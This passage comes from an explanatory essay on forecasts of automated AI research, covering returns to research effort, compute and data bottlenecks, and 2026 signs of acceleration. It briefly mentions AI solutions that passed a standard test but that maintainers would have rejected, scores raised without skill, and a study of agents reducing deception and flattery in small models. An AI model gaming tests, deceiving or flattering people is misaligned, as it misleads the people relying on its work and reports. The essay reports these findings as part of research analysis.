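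The underlying disagreement is about how small an experiment can be and still predict results in a large model. Some improvements appear only at scale, as the history of neural networks showed. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, a company could run a thousand of them for the price of one full-size experiment. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind would not remove the bottleneck in the long run. AI systems might remove it if they kept getting better at learning from small tests.

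Better research taste has the same effect in the formula as more computing power, because it means choosing better experiments. If a model had the same advantage in real research as the best model had in Sherburn's test, every ceiling in the table would be 2.3 times as high.

### Whether each round of progress pays for the next

These formulas describe a single step, but automated research would be a loop in which better software lets the same chips run more or faster AI researchers, who improve the software again. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which slows the loop. Forecasters summarise the balance between these two effects in a number called the returns to research effort, $r$. Each time the total amount of research ever done doubles, the effective AI workforce doubles $r$ times. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above one and slows if it is below one.

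Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of $r$ by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If AI took over all the research, $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, then within about a year and a half AI progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

How quickly progress accelerates depends heavily on where $r$ falls within that range. In the simplest version of the model, with no duplicated effort, an $r$ of 1.9 means the AI workforce must double about seven times before progress is ten times as fast. With an $r$ of 1.2, it must double about 20 times, a millionfold increase that must come entirely from better software on the same chips.

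Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to how such models add up researchers. In these models, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Merton thought many lesser scientists could eventually match a genius, but Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research. The paper separates how many research tasks AI can do from how much work it does per unit of computing power.

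In this model, progress accelerates for good only if AI's range of tasks and its efficiency both improve fast enough. Without efficiency gains, the same chips have to cover more work as AI learns new tasks. If AI becomes more efficient but learns no new tasks, the tasks that only humans can do limit progress. Lasting acceleration requires both returns to exceed one. They are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but the uncertainty is so wide that lasting acceleration occurred in 49% of simulations. The rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten, accounts for 45% of the uncertainty.

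This 49% is an incomplete forecast because the model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the computing power for their experiments, the bottleneck that worries many sceptics.

To test whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers. The first is the percentage improvement in algorithms from 1% more research effort, which they put at about 1. The second is the proportional gain in research effort when AI scores one point higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The third is the number of points AI gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, which is roughly 6.5. The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds one, which requires each point to add more than about 15% to research effort.

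Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is probably an overestimate. Even that is a productivity gain of only 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

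### Who expects what

The AI Futures Project is the best-known group to forecast a very strong acceleration. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, AI research in the group's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* becomes 2, 4, 100 and finally 1,000 times as productive. In the scenario, coding agents develop research taste as they mature into research agents that understand experiments better. Multipliers this large imply that AI labour grows much faster than ideas become harder to find.

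More recent forecasts give later dates. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa reduced the group's newer model to eight parameters. His version, described in METR's *Notes*, predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, pushed his forecast back by a few years and then moved it 11 months earlier, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.

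Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 60% chance that AI research will happen without any human involvement by the end of 2028. In *Automating AI Research*, he argues that research taste plays a small role. He thinks AI cannot yet invent radically new ideas, but the field mostly advances when people scale up a system, see what breaks and fix it. In his view, AI could do that work without brilliant insights, although progress would be slower. If he is right, the rare insights behind methods such as the transformer matter less to the forecast than the engineering done between them.

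Tom Davidson of Forethought, a co-author of the paper by Chan and colleagues, expects AI to find the insights too. Today's systems need far more data than people do, but a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, so a more efficient way of learning must exist. Davidson thinks automated researchers would probably find one quickly.

The sceptics disagree about what would slow AI down. Interconnects argued in 2025 that *AI 2027* wrongly treats research as a problem of implementation and efficiency, when it depends on looking through data, building intuition and betting on large experiments. It also doubted that companies would give automated researchers billions of dollars' worth of scarce computing power. AI's mathematical results have since made one of its supporting points out of date, that AI had made no discoveries despite having read so much.

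Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks AI will be short of practice. People get good at most things only by doing them, and AI companies have little data on people doing most jobs. Text about a task is often a poor substitute, as commentary would be for someone learning chess. A company that improved its AI only against its own tests might raise the scores without improving the skill. There is some evidence for this in programming, where METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed a standard test.

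Reed's main claim is about AI that is superhuman at everything, so it could be true even if AI research sped up greatly. Cunningham and colleagues model how this could happen if AI improves more at finding better algorithms than at other valuable work. But Transformer reports that Reed also expects the need for data to slow AI research. He counts research taste among the skills that take real experience to learn, and expects automated researchers to be weakest at inventing new paradigms. He and Davidson therefore disagree mainly about how much real-world data a general learning method needs. Nobody has built such a method, so the evidence cannot yet settle their disagreement.

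Data could also run short within AI research. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, note that nobody is producing a second internet and that improving a fixed collection has limits. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. AI can generate and check its own examples in programming and mathematics, but this helps less in fields such as biology.

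Researchers at Epoch AI have done much of the work on computing bottlenecks, but Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls very rapid improvement after full automation "quite plausible", because the known bottlenecks do not clearly seem strong enough to prevent it. It questions forecasts of what would follow, since forecasters rarely work out how hard it would be to build a particular technology, such as molecular machines, even with a vast supply of AI workers.

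Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that changes in people and organisations will determine how soon the effects arrive. They take automated AI research seriously but do not assume it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Research taste is mostly open-ended, so on this view AI's research taste should improve later than its coding. Their argument relies more on slow change outside AI companies than on diminishing returns inside them.

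### Signs of acceleration in 2026

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026) calculates that the loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

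The timing partly fits the idea that AI is speeding up AI research. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But the fall in loss began around February, early in that period, and a model released in March must have depended on earlier work.

A backlog of human ideas and unused computing power could be a more ordinary explanation for the sudden drop in loss, according to the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and a senior executive described the model of March 2026 as two years of research coming together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. That earlier pace was unusually slow, which makes the sevenfold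 ratio look more dramatic. If the backlog explains the drop, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used the backlog up.

Loss also doesn't reflect much of what makes current models capable. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from success and failure at tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published a loss curve for his company but stressed the same limitation.

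Broader measures of capability show no matching break in 2026. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish site Techkoll, describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Capability did speed up earlier. According to the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If AI coding agents caused the second change, the first would need another explanation, since agents were poor in 2024. Large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic may have adopted later, could explain both.

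Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models. One of its four measures, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, shows no acceleration. So there is good evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence that automated AI research caused it.

Tests of specific research tasks give more direct evidence. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and flattery. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Clark describes another test, in which models try to make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A person would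 need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

Both tests give a clear score and quick feedback, unlike the TASTE test of research proposals, on which models did much worse. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can finish in hours or days.

The amount of thinking AI can do is also growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), it estimated that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, but it expects growth to slow. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first counts only new chips and the second counts all chips sold so far. Most agents also do not do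 AI research.

As a rough guide, one can still use these growth rates for $K$ (computing power) and $L$ (thinking) in the economists' formula. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, research output would grow 3.2-fold in a year, compared with 2.5-fold if thinking had grown only as fast as computing power. At that elasticity, the faster growth in agents speeds up research only moderately.

### How well human history transfers

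AI research differs from most of the older cases in ways that make thinking more valuable. One system can read the literature of every field. A company can run as many copies of a good researcher as its chips allow. The experiments are software, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to divide or patients to relapse. Barnett's study of past innovations found that many of the experiments are also small.

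Chan and colleagues note that the largest experiments, leading training runs, can take three months or more. A company that had to learn from each run before starting the next could complete only about four a year, however fast its researchers thought. It could shorten this wait by improving one model repeatedly after pretraining or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how much time either would save.

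It is hard to tell from the history of AI how progress would change if only staff or only computing power grew, because staff at the leading companies and the world's stock of AI chips have both recently grown about threefold a year, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Human history also has no example of a research workforce growing as fast as an automated one might. Chan and colleagues calculate that efficiency gains at today's pace could expand a fully automated workforce 100-fold in months or years, while the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

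Each kind of historical evidence therefore bears on a different part of a forecast, and most of it does so loosely.

| Evidence | What it can inform | How loosely |
|---|---|---|
| Divided delays, such as CRISPR's | $f$, the share of the time that thinking could save | Very loosely; a few famous cases, mostly slowed by laboratory work |
| Sleeping papers | The part of $f$ that better reading could save | Very loosely; citations rarely show why a paper slept |
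| Invention gaps | The gain when $L$ grows and $K$ does not | Loosely; hindsight affects the dates |
| Late neural network methods | $p$, through how often ideas needed larger machines | Less loosely; the field is the same, but computing and staff grew together |
| AI's mathematical proofs | The gain when experiments hardly matter | Closely for mathematics, but only as an upper limit for AI research |
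| Peer review and tests of taste | How much researchers learn from each unit of $K$ | Loosely; most tests reward agreement or citations |
| Multiple discovery | How much parallel researchers duplicate one another | Loosely; human rivals are not copies of one model |
| Falling output per researcher | $r$, the returns to research effort | Loosely; other inputs changed too |

Duplicated research could determine whether progress accelerates at all. Growth models usually represent duplication with an exponent, $\lambda$, so that ten times as many researchers do $10^{\lambda}$ times as much work. If one group has a 2 to 10% chance of making a discovery each year, ten independent groups cut the average wait by a factor of 6.5 to 9, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.8 to 0.96. If the ten groups think so much alike that they are only as productive as three independent ones, $\lambda$ falls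 to about 0.45.

The value of $r$ is proportional to $\lambda$. Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9 comes from the record of human researchers. If AI copies duplicated one another's work as much as the ten groups that did the work of three, that range would drop to roughly 0.6 to 1, and progress would fade instead of accelerating. But copies might duplicate less than people do, because they can divide up the work and share results within minutes. Companies could measure the duplication by giving the same research problems to different numbers of copies and counting how many distinct useful ideas they produce.
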